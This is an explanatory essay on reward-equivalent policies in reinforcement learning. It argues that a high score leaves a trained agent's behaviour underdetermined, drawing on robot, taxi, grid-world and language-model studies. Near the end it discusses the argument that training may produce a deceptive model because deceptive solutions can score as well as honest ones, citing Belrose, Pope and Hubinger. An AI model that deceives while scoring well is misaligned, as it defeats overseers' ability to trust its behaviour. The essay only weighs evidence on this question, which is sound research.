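# Reward-equivalent policies: why a high score does not determine how a trained agent behaves

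## Policies, rewards and what it means for two policies to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robot controllers and game-playing programs, and more recently to adjust large language models after their initial training on text. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Many policies that act differently can earn the same or nearly the same reward, and a training run produces only one of them.

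For example, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in a physics simulator to make a robot arm put a peg into a hole. A controller received a reward of 1 when the peg sat correctly in the hole, up to 0.1 for keeping the gripper near the peg, and up to 0.1 for bringing the peg close to its final pose. It received penalties for large or jerky movements and for physically invalid states. The reward did not specify how to turn the peg the right way round. Some training runs produced a controller that drops the peg above the hole and grasps it again at a better angle, but other runs, started from a different random seed, did not. On their project page, Yin and colleagues show another solution, in which the arm uses the hole itself to turn the peg.

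Two of these controllers could have the same success rate in simulation even if one drops the peg and the other doesn't. (Equal success is a slight idealisation. Yin and colleagues report about 95% simulated success on the task and call the dropping trick effective in simulation, but they give no figures for each seed.) On a real robot, the controller that drops the peg would do worse, because the trick needs precise timing and an accurate gripper, and small errors in the simulator's physics spoil it. The team therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. They report that this test correlates well with performance on the real robot. They needed this second criterion after training because the reward did not determine which policy to choose.

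### Policy, return and the near-optimal set

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probability of each situation following each action, and a reward for each action in each situation. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the peg controller, a situation is the recent position of the arm and the objects, and an action is a small movement of the gripper. For a language model, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action, so the policy gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

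The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Most authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and either way its only reward is 1, at step 4. With γ = 0.9, both routes have a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. A detour that arrives one step later has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The left and right routes are reward-equivalent because they are different behaviours with the same return, and any mixture of the two is also reward-equivalent to them. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) states more generally that when several trajectories earn the maximal reward, a policy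 that always takes one of them is exactly as good as a policy that spreads its choices over all of them.

Exact ties are a narrow category, so it helps to allow a tolerance. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, define the near-optimal set as all policies π in a stated class F that satisfy

J⋆ − J(π) ≤ ε

where J⋆ is the best return that any policy can achieve and ε is the tolerance. In the pillar example the detour falls short by 0.066, so it lies outside the set at ε = 0.05 and inside it at ε = 0.1.

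The size of the set depends heavily on the class F, which might include all policies, only deterministic ones, or only those that a particular training pipeline can produce. The tolerance also depends on the scale of the return. Shihab and colleagues multiply the return by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 when each reward lies in that range. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 on their scale is a gap of 1 on the ordinary scale.

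Two peg controllers that succeed equally often can still have different returns. If dropping and re-grasping the peg takes longer, discounting slightly lowers the return, and the movement penalties may also change the difference. The two controllers are therefore more likely to be near-equivalent, with returns within some ε of each other, than exactly equivalent.

The last piece of formal equipment is occupancy, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

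d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Up to a constant factor, a policy's return is the sum of occupancy times reward over all situations and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) starts from this standard result. Two policies therefore have the same return exactly when the differences between their occupancies, each multiplied by the reward for that situation and action, add up to zero. This is a single equation, but the occupancy in a realistic task has an enormous number of entries, so policies can differ in many ways and still have the same return.

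The starting point is the set of parameters from which reward training begins, which are random weights for a small agent such as the peg controller and the weights of a pretrained model for a language model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights, the order of the data and the actions the policy samples while it explores. Researchers usually run several seeds, but *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) points out that they tend to reduce the runs to one number, the best or the average performance. A table of average scores would not show that a policy dropped the peg.

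### Three levels of sameness

"The same policy" can mean the same return, the same observable behaviour or the same internal computation.

Two policies that earn the same return under one reward function may earn different returns under another. For example, a small penalty each time the gripper opens would give the peg controllers different returns.

Two policies have the same observable behaviour when they take the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation they reach. Their occupancies are then equal. A policy affects its return only through its occupancies, so the two policies earn the same return under every possible reward on those situations and actions.

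*AutoQD* (2025) describes occupancy as a complete characterisation of a policy's behaviour. This is right for situations the policy visits, because dividing d(s, a) by the total for situation s gives the probability of action a there. Where the policy never goes, that total is zero and the division is undefined. Shihab and colleagues note that occupancy therefore does not identify what a policy would do in unreachable situations. This matters when the environment changes and those situations start to occur.

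Two networks have the same internal computation if they arrive at their actions in the same way. Requiring identical parameters would be too strict, because renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change its function. Researchers instead compare some summary of the computation, such as which inputs most influence the output. Two networks that match on such a summary may still differ in other respects.

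Policies that perform the same computation behave the same way in the same environment, and policies that behave the same way get the same return. Neither implication holds in reverse. The peg controllers show that policies with similar scores can behave differently. Testing whether policies with identical behaviour can perform different computations takes a more careful experiment.

### The Rashomon effect in sequential decisions

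The background to that experiment comes from statistics. Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for a situation in which many different models in a class have about the same minimal error rate. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. In Breiman's simplest example, a statistician wants the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one while pointing to different variables as important. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from random initial weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that someone who fits models to data cannot tell from the fit which model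 generated the data.

In December 2025, Gross, Betten and Spieker applied the Rashomon effect to policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their environment simulates a taxi that must pick up passengers and deliver them without running out of fuel. The policy sees ten features, including the taxi's position, the fuel level, the passenger's location and destination, and the number of jobs done. It chooses from six actions: moving in one of four directions, picking up a passenger and dropping one off.

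Gross and colleagues first used a model checker, a program that computes the exact probabilities of a system's possible behaviors, to find an optimal policy for completing five jobs. They recorded the policy's action in every state and trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to imitate those actions without using a reward. To compare the networks exactly, their software started from the initial state, computed the network's action, added every state that could follow, and repeated this for each new state until it had a complete map of where the network could go and with what probability. Unlike success rates measured over trials, these maps aren't affected by luck, which in a random environment can make the same policy succeed on one trial and fail on the next.

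The 100 networks fell into ten behavioural classes. The largest contained 82 networks, which finished all five jobs with probability 1 and behaved identically in every state they could reach, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the taxi. Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features for each of these networks by how strongly a small change in the feature would alter the output. The printed rankings for 21 of these networks show nine different orders. The differences are modest. All 21 rankings put the "done" flag first, and fuel comes second in some and third in others.

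They also had consequences when the task changed. Gross and colleagues gave five of the networks more than five jobs to complete. The table shows the probability of completing them all.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
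| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the taxi has seven jobs, the five networks range from certain failure to certain success. The likely reason is that a taxi continuing after its fifth job enters states it could not reach in training, and agreement on the old states does not constrain what the networks do in the new ones. The experiment establishes that networks can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It does not show which difference in the rankings led to which failure, and it covers only five networks in one small environment. Because the networks learned by imitation, it also provides no direct evidence about training on reward.

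Researchers use the name "Rashomon" for two kinds of difference between models, and a result about one does not carry over to the other. Breiman required only about equal error, so his models may disagree on individual cases. Shihab and colleagues follow that usage when they apply the word to policies with near-optimal returns and different occupancies. Gross and colleagues require identical behaviour and look for differences inside the network.

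### What could fix a trained policy's behaviour

If the score leaves the behaviour open, something else in the training process must have closed it. There are four candidates.

Reward differences are an obvious influence on how a trained agent behaves, because training makes behaviours that earn more reward more likely. This is why the successful peg controllers all get the peg into the hole. A controller that waved the gripper about would have earned much less reward.

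Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and a learning algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how equally scoring solutions can differ in systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers. They argue that choices engineers make for convenience, such as how to set the initial weights or how fast to shrink the learning steps, can determine how a model behaves in the real world even when they don't change its test score.

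The starting point matters most when training begins from a model that can already do a lot. Soubki and colleagues treat each training update as a re-weighting of responses the model could already give. Under that assumption, a response with probability zero stays at zero, however much reward it would have earned. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the research group Geodesic studies how a model's properties before reward training affect the outcome, and attributes the effect partly to a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

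Chance is whatever changes when only the random seed changes. The taxi experiment isolates it, because all 100 networks learned from the same data and differed only in their seeds. For a small agent, chance overlaps with the starting point, because the seed also determines the initial weights. It is simplest to count the particular weights drawn as chance and the method of drawing them as part of the inductive bias. By contrast, several training runs of a pretrained language model can start from the same parameters and still diverge because they sample different responses.

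These causes can act together, and a behaviour may need more than one of them. The question is which of them produced the behaviour of a trained policy that scores near the maximum. Reward can be one of the causes even when final returns are equal. Early in training, while the policy was still bad at the task, one way of handling the peg may have earned more reward than another, and that behaviour may have persisted long after the advantage disappeared.

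## How many policies reach the same score

The peg controllers and the taxi networks show that different policies can earn the same reward, but not how many such policies there are. In a very small environment, the number can be worked out by hand.

One example is a five-by-five grid with a goal in one corner. In each of the other 24 cells, the agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for every move. The best policies are therefore the ones that reach the goal in the fewest moves.

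A deterministic policy assigns one move to each cell. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) states that there are kⁿ such policies for k actions and n situations. With four moves and 24 cells, the grid has 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸ of them, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. One bit is a choice between two options, so writing down a complete policy takes 48 bits, two for each cell.

Suppose first that an episode can start in any cell. A policy then gets the best possible return only if every move brings the agent a step closer to the goal. The eight cells in the goal's row and column have one such move each. The other 16 cells have two, one towards the goal's row and one towards its column. The choice in one cell does not affect which choices are good in another, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 optimal policies. Specifying one of them takes 16 bits, so requiring optimality fixes the other 32.

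The number grows this fast because equally good options multiply. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proved a general result of this kind for long-run average reward. If two policies are optimal, then so is any policy that takes its action in each situation from one or the other. (The proof assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of situations.)

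Now suppose that every episode starts in the corner opposite the goal. The agent needs four moves across and four moves down, which it can make in 70 different orders. Each of these shortest paths passes through eight cells before it reaches the goal. The agent never reaches the other 16 cells, so the policy's moves there make no difference, and 4¹⁶ policies follow each path. That makes 70 × 4¹⁶ optimal policies, or about 3 × 10¹¹. Specifying one of them takes about 38 bits, so optimality fixes only about 10 of the 48 bits needed to specify a policy.

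*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a policy optimal if it has the best return for a given distribution of starting situations, and uniformly optimal if it has the best return for every such distribution. A policy that is only optimal can have bad moves in situations it never visits, so combining moves from two optimal policies can produce one that is not optimal. For example, one optimal policy might go right from the start and have a useless upward move in the cell below, while another goes down from the start. A policy that combines the second's downward move with the first's upward move would go back and forth between the two cells forever.

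The table also includes a third case, with γ = 0.9, in which the agent still starts in the far corner but its return may be up to 0.1 below the best.

| Start and tolerance | Policies that qualify | Different behaviours among them | Bits fixed, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell, ε = 0 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 32 |
| Far corner, ε = 0 | about 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 70 | about 9.9 |
| Far corner, ε = 0.1 | about 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 294 | about 9.6 |

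Fixing a single start instead of allowing any start multiplies the number of optimal policies by more than four million and divides the number of behaviours by more than 900. The 70 paths are the relevant count for predicting what the agent will do from the far corner, but the number of policies matters if the agent will later start in a different cell, because it may then reach cells it doesn't visit now.

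The tolerance also affects the number of behaviours and the number of policies differently. The shortest paths take eight moves and have a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The 224 next-shortest paths take ten moves and have a return of about 0.35, so they qualify at ε = 0.1. Including them more than quadruples the number of behaviours but raises the number of policies by only 20%.

Counts also do not directly give probabilities. If someone draws one of the 65,536 uniformly optimal policies at random and starts it in the far corner, the 70 paths are not equally likely. A path along two edges of the grid passes through four cells with a free choice, so its probability is 1/16. A path through the cell diagonally next to the goal passes through seven such cells, so its probability is 1/128.

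### Where the freedom comes from

Larger environments, like the grid, allow alternative routes, which do not have to be physical. A language model that must fix two unrelated bugs in a program can fix either one first, and the tests will pass either way. Ten unrelated steps can be done in 3,628,800 different orders.

Policies can also follow different conventions without changing their score. A variable in a program can have any name as long as the program uses it consistently. Two cooperating players score equally well whether they agree that a raised hand means "go left" or "go right". But the convention can matter a great deal to an outsider. For example, players from different training runs may give the signal opposite meanings.

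A reward function also leaves out much of how an agent does a task, such as the way a peg controller turns the peg. Similarly, a reward based only on whether the final answer is correct stays the same whatever the tone of the explanation before it.

Rare situations have little effect on the return, even if the agent behaves very badly in them. If an episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a situation, the worst possible behaviour from that point onwards lowers the return by at most 1/10,000 of the range of possible returns. At any tolerance larger than that, a policy can do anything in the rare situation and remain near-optimal. Situations that never occur in training, like the 16 unvisited cells in the grid, do not affect the return at all.

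Finally, tolerance admits policies that score slightly worse. In a standard teaching example, an agent walks from one corner of a grid to another beside a cliff, losing one point per step and many more for a fall. *CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) notes that one classic learning algorithm finds the short path along the edge and another finds a longer, safer path. The paper calls both kinds of policy optimal because both solve the task. Under the stricter definition, the longer path qualifies only within some ε because its return is lower.

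Some tolerance is unavoidable in practice because nobody measures returns exactly. If two controllers each succeed in 95% of 1,000 trials, their true success rates could still differ by two percentage points.

The options from these sources multiply together, as they do across the cells of the grid. An environment with 20 independent choices between two equally good options has about a million equivalent policies, even if each choice is trivial.

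### Occupancy Rashomon capacity

Counting policies one by one doesn't work when they can randomise. In the grid, a policy could move right at the start with a probability of 0.5, 0.51 or any other probability, so infinitely many policies are optimal. Most of them are almost the same, so a useful measure has to group policies that behave nearly alike and count the groups.

Shihab and colleagues do this by comparing the policies' occupancies. They measure the difference between two policies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies:

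TV(d₁, d₂) = ½ Σ | d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a) |

The distance is 0 when the policies behave identically and 1 when they have no situation and action in common. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount. The occupancy Rashomon capacity of a policy class F at tolerance ε is then

C(ε) = log₂ N( D(ε), 1/H, TV )

The set D(ε) contains the occupancies of all policies in F whose return is within ε of the best. N is the smallest number of balls needed to cover this set, where each ball contains every occupancy within a distance of 1/H of its centre. A capacity of 10 bits means it takes 1,024 balls to cover the near-optimal behaviours.

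In the grid with a single start, with γ = 0.9, H is 10 and the radius is 0.1. The two paths along the edges have no move in common before the goal, and their distance is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57, so they need separate balls. Two paths that differ only in the order of their first two moves are 0.19 apart. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability is 0.095 from each, so a ball centred on it covers both. The 70 paths therefore need fewer than 70 balls, and the capacity of the deterministic optimal policies is less than log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits. Shihab and colleagues list this logarithm for several grids, and it rises to 11.74 bits for the 3,432 shortest paths of an 8 by 8 grid. These figures count paths, so they are upper limits on the capacity of the deterministic optimal policies.

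Most of the paths differ substantially from one another. Shihab and colleagues compared all 252 shortest paths in a 6 by 6 grid with one that runs along two edges. Only 16 of the 252, including the edge path itself, shared at least half of their ten steps with it.

The capacity depends on the policy class. In an environment that Shihab and colleagues constructed, the agent is randomly assigned to one of M corridors, and every step earns the same reward whatever the agent does. They consider M policies, each of which acts unusually in a different corridor and normally in the others. The capacity of this class is exactly log₂ M, or 10 bits for 1,024 corridors. If the class also includes policies that act unusually in any combination of corridors, the capacity can be much larger, even though the environment and reward are the same.

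The radius, 1/H, limits which differences between policies the capacity can detect. It equals 1 − γ, the weight of an episode's first step. Two policies that differ only in situations with a combined occupancy below 1/H always fit in one ball. With γ = 0.99, this covers any difference confined to less than 1% of discounted behaviour. The capacity therefore leaves out many differences in rare situations, which are one of the main places where near-optimal policies can differ. In the corridor example, the M policies count as different only because Shihab and colleagues made H large compared with the number of corridors. They set it to 16 times that number, but any large enough multiple would have worked.

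The capacity is also hard to compute, because it requires the whole set of near-optimal occupancies. Shihab and colleagues warn that covering this set exactly may take time exponential in the capacity. They designed the measure to analyse how hard it is for an auditor to identify a policy, and constructed examples are enough for that purpose. They also show how a designer could reduce the capacity to zero by subtracting from the return a large enough penalty for distance from one trusted optimal policy, though the designer must already have such a policy.

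### Guessing the weights at random

Another approach, which requires no knowledge of the near-optimal set, is to draw networks at random and see what fraction of them do well. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, applied it to five standard control tasks with three very small architectures: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. For each architecture they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution and ran every network for 20 episodes without any training.

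In CartPole, an agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and the maximum score is 200. Oller and colleagues count an average above 195 as a solution. More than 300 of the 10,000 networks without a hidden layer reached it.

The other tasks were much harder. Oller and colleagues repeated each draw with and without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), so the table shows the best average score among 60,000 networks per task. Higher scores are better, and the thresholds come from public leaderboards.

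| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −72.8 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

In MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, only the largest architecture without bias terms produced a solution, and fewer than one in a thousand of its networks succeeded. On the last three tasks, no network reached the threshold. Oller and colleagues still list MountainCar among the tasks that simple networks can solve, which is generous given that the best score, −120.2, fell short of the threshold. When none of 10,000 draws succeeds, the true fraction of networks with that architecture that solve the task is probably below 0.03% and could be zero.

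The result is a fraction of weight space, not a count of different behaviours. A CartPole network without a hidden layer has eight weights, four for each of its two outputs, and pushes in the direction with the larger output. Its action therefore depends only on the four differences between corresponding weights, and doubling all four differences does not change the action. So many of the 300 or more successful networks could be nearly the same policy. Alami Chehboune and colleagues sampled successful CartPole networks by a different method and found that the weights of successive networks were close to multiples of one another. They also warn that networks with unrelated weights can still behave alike.

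The fraction also depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from, and Oller and colleagues acknowledge that the method seems unsuited to large networks. The chance of drawing a working language model at random is negligible. Researchers can instead sample weights near those of a network that already works, as is done to estimate the volume around trained networks.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did this for pretrained language models. They added random noise to all the weights of a model and recorded how often the score on a task went up by at least a margin m:

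δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the original weights and s is the score. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this fraction rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola also tested 500 of the altered models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped on one task tended to hurt on others. Two altered models can therefore have the same score on one task and quite different abilities on others.

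This fraction is measured against the original model's score rather than the best possible score, so it is not the size of a near-optimal set. The original model can be very weak. On the arithmetic game Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.8% before the procedure and 63.6% after it, so an altered model that scored 15% would have counted as an improvement but still been far below the best known result.

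The 63.6% came from a vote among the best altered models, and there is some dispute about what such votes show. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave the model's output a fixed random preference for some words over others. They then selected and voted in the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7% with the same number of samples. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain the gain without a dense neighbourhood of expert models, though they do not rule out that one exists.

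A vote among models can also do better than the individual models, so tests of single models are more informative here. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each of 18 models, the procedure generated 300 randomly changed versions and kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions. On new questions, on average only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original, and for six of the 18 models none did. When many changed versions appear better on a small test set, much of that is due to luck in the selection.

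### Searching for different solutions

Random guessing finds nothing when good policies are rare. Diversity-seeking algorithms instead train several policies at once and reward them for differing from one another, as long as each still does the task well. These algorithms may miss some policies, so the number of distinct policies they find is a lower bound on the number of near-optimal behaviours.

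Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced a method called structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A single network receives an extra input z, which stays fixed for a whole episode and in effect selects one of several policies. A second network learns to predict z from the situations the agent visits. The reward for training is

r + α · 1[ R ≥ R⋆ − ε ] · ( log q(z | s) − log p(z) )

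In this formula, r is the ordinary reward, q(z | s) is the probability the second network gives the correct z in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that z at random. The bracket 1[...] equals 1 when the policy's return R is within ε of R⋆, the return from ordinary training, and 0 otherwise. A policy therefore earns a bonus for being recognisable only while it performs well. Kumar and colleagues set ε to 10% of R⋆ in their main experiments.

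Five policies were trained for a simulated two-legged walker, and one of the walker's joints was then pushed for a few time steps near the start of each episode. The table shows the returns from one training run.

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
| 30 | 884 | 810 | 384 | 243 | 838 |
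| 50 | 788 | 19 | 381 | 656 | 185 |
| 70 | 475 | 514 | 28 | 55 | 6 |

In the training environment, the worst policy earns 89% as much as the best. Under a force of 50, returns range from 19 to 788. Policies 2, 4 and 5 differ by less than 3 points without the push but by more than 600 points with it. Individual entries look noisy, since policy 2 does far better under a force of 70 than under 50, and a single training run cannot show how typical the pattern is. Even so, the spread under force is much too large to predict from the training returns.

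Kumar and colleagues also argue that every deterministic policy in the near-optimal set is the best policy for some altered version of the environment, which gives a theoretical reason to want the whole set. Their method is guaranteed to cover the set only if there are at least as many values of z as policies to cover, which would be 3 × 10¹¹ for the 5 by 5 grid with a single start. Their control experiments used five values, and they leave open how many a given situation needs.

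*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that measures differences between policies directly. It computes the average positions and velocities of the body's joints under each policy, and rewards a policy when its averages are far from those of the most similar policy in the set. One policy receives only the ordinary reward. The others must earn at least a fixed share of that policy's return, and the algorithm adjusts the balance between the ordinary reward and the diversity reward during training to keep their returns above this minimum.

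Zahavy and colleagues searched for ten policies that make a simulated walker stand, each with at least 90% of the first one's return. Some of the walkers stand on both legs and some on one leg, with the other lifted forwards or backwards. Others spread their legs or stamp. When they lowered the required share of the return, the policies moved further apart, as expected if a lower threshold allows more policies. When they searched for more policies, it became harder to keep each one far from its nearest neighbour.

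The experimenters chose the number ten and also defined what counts as a difference. Under their definition, two walkers with the same average joint positions and velocities are identical even if they make their movements in a different order. Quality-diversity algorithms, a related group of methods from evolutionary computing, keep a large collection of good solutions that differ in behaviour. Some arrange the collection as a grid of behaviour types, so the number of solutions also depends on how finely researchers divide the grid.

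This approach can find policies that ordinary training would almost never produce. In a simple navigation task, Kumar and colleagues trained six policies with their method, which rewards the agent for finding different routes, and six with an ordinary algorithm. Nearly all of the ordinary algorithm's runs followed a straight line to the goal, while their method produced distinct routes that scored nearly as well.

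### Language models

The same approach works for language models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that gives one model numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and compares its answers to the same prompt in six of them. An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the closest of the other five, but only if a separate scoring model rates it above a threshold. Each prompt's threshold depends on the scores of five answers from the model before this training and lies somewhat above the lowest score.

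When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original model, Qwen3-8B, gave 18. At least 40 different answers were therefore acceptable under the quality reward. This count depends on a lenient threshold, and naming a colour is an unusually open question.

Even a modest number of acceptable answers per prompt allows an enormous number of policies. If 100 prompts each have 40 acceptable answers, there are 40¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁰, deterministic policies that answer every prompt acceptably. A policy that varies its answers could mix the 40 answers to each prompt in any proportion.

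No one appears to have published a count of the near-optimal policies for any large language-model environment. Counting them is hard even for a single prompt. In the grid, we can easily tell which moves are good without trying them, because they bring the agent closer to the goal. Most prompts have no such rule, so the only way to find out whether a response would earn a high reward is to write it and have it scored.

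## Why a high score does not show that reward fixed the behaviour

When a trained agent scores well and also does something distinctive, people often explain the distinctive behaviour by saying that training rewarded it. The existence of many near-optimal policies weakens this explanation. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Many policies reach the agent's score.
2. Some of these policies show a behaviour B, and others show an alternative to B.
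3. The score is the same with B as with the alternative.

A score cannot explain why an agent behaves one way when another behaviour would earn the same score. For example, a 95% success rate doesn't explain why a controller drops a peg and grasps it again, because a controller that never drops the peg could succeed just as often.

The premises can be false. On the five-by-five grid, an agent that takes a shortest path never moves away from the goal. Its score fully explains this, because no policy with that score ever does. The argument applies only to behaviours that vary among policies with the same score.

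Training on reward explains why the agent scores well, since it made high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score can't explain why the agent does B rather than its alternative, because both get the same score. An explanation has to identify something that affected the two behaviours differently.

The point can also be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone is deciding between two hypotheses about a trained agent: that reward favoured B over the alternative during training, or that something else led to B, such as inductive bias or chance. Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that the agent scores well:

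new odds = old odds × Pr(high score | reward favoured B) / Pr(high score | something else led to B)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Successful training produces high scores under both hypotheses, so the ratio is close to one. If 95% of runs would reach a high score under the first hypothesis and 93% under the second, the ratio is about 1.02, and someone who began at 50% for the first hypothesis should move to 50.5%. The score also doesn't show that reward was irrelevant to B. Better evidence would be a result that the two hypotheses predict differently, such as how often B appears when the reward changes.

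### The wall-hugging test

Repeated training runs can show that something favours a behaviour even when the score cannot. Suppose a researcher trains 20 agents on the grid with different seeds, always starting them in the corner opposite the goal. All 20 learn a shortest path, and 19 follow one edge to the next corner and then another edge to the goal. Only two of the 70 shortest paths do this. All 70 have the same return, so the final return cannot explain why the agents favour the edges.

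Luck is not a plausible explanation either. The table shows how likely various results would be if each run picked its solution at random. In the middle column, the 70 paths are equally likely. In the last column, the 65,536 policies that are optimal from every cell are equally likely, which gives each wall-hugging path a probability of 1/16.

| Wall-hugging agents out of 20 | Equally likely paths | Equally likely policies |
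|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| Chance of 5 or more | 0.02% | 9.5% |
| Chance of 19 or more | 9 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Nineteen out of 20 is practically impossible under either assumption, so something the runs share must favour the walls. The cause may be how the code breaks ties. Many programs pick the action with the highest estimated value and, when several are tied, take the first in the list. If "down" comes first, an agent with accurate estimates moves down until it reaches the wall and then goes across, whatever the seed. If "right" came first, it would follow the other two edges.

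The table also shows that arguments of this kind can't make a prediction from a count alone. They also need a probability for each item counted. If only five of the 20 agents hugged the walls, the result would be strong evidence of a preference under one assumption and unremarkable under the other.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce a deceptive model because there are more ways for a deceptive model to score well than for an honest one. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and is then given ten new yes-or-no questions. It could answer them in 1,024 ways, all compatible with perfect performance in training, but only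 11 of those ways get at least nine answers right. If all 1,024 were equally likely, the network would have about a 1% chance of doing that well. Real networks often do much better, so it is wrong to assume that every way of answering that fits the training data is equally likely.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that this shows a problem with counting functions, but not with counting in general. Hubinger would instead count the ways of implementing a function and give simpler implementations more weight. A network that has learned a general rule then gets more weight than one that has memorised its examples and answers everything else arbitrarily, so the count no longer implies that networks cannot generalise. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but someone who argues that most near-optimal policies have B now has to show that the weighting matches what the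 training process really produces, and an appeal to simplicity alone does not establish that.

This dispute doesn't affect the three-premise argument, which doesn't use proportions. The argument requires only that training could have produced policies with B and policies without B that reach the same score. Proportions matter for further claims, such as that B is surprisingly common among trained agents. In the grid, the evidence for that claim is strong because 19 out of 20 is far from the proportion expected under either way of counting. A researcher who got five out of 20 would have to justify one way of counting before making the same claim.

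### Reward earned on the way

Even when two finished policies have the same return, reward may have favoured one of them earlier, while the agent was still clumsy.

The grid has a small effect of this kind. Suppose an agent follows a shortest path, but one of its eight moves, chosen at random, goes in a random direction, after which the agent continues by a shortest route. With γ = 0.9, the 70 paths no longer have the same expected return, which now ranges from 0.389 to 0.394. A random move does less harm beside the starting walls, where the wall blocks a move away from the goal, than beside the goal's walls, where the wall blocks a move towards it. The best paths therefore follow a starting wall but turn off one cell before the corner.

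A wall-hugging path earns 0.391, so in this case the reward earned during exploration would push agents very slightly towards a different path and would not explain why 19 agents hug the walls. But another pattern of errors could favour the walls, and in other environments the effect can be much larger. In the cliff example, an agent that still makes occasional random moves loses heavily on the short path along the edge and very little on the longer one. More generally, if slightly worse versions of a policy earn very little, training is less likely to arrive at that policy, even if the policy itself scores as well as any other.

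A final score cannot explain why an agent does B rather than an equally good alternative, but the history of rewards during training might. Equal final returns therefore do not show that reward did not cause B. To test the historical explanation, a researcher would need records from the middle of training that show how much reward the agent received when it did B and when it did something else.

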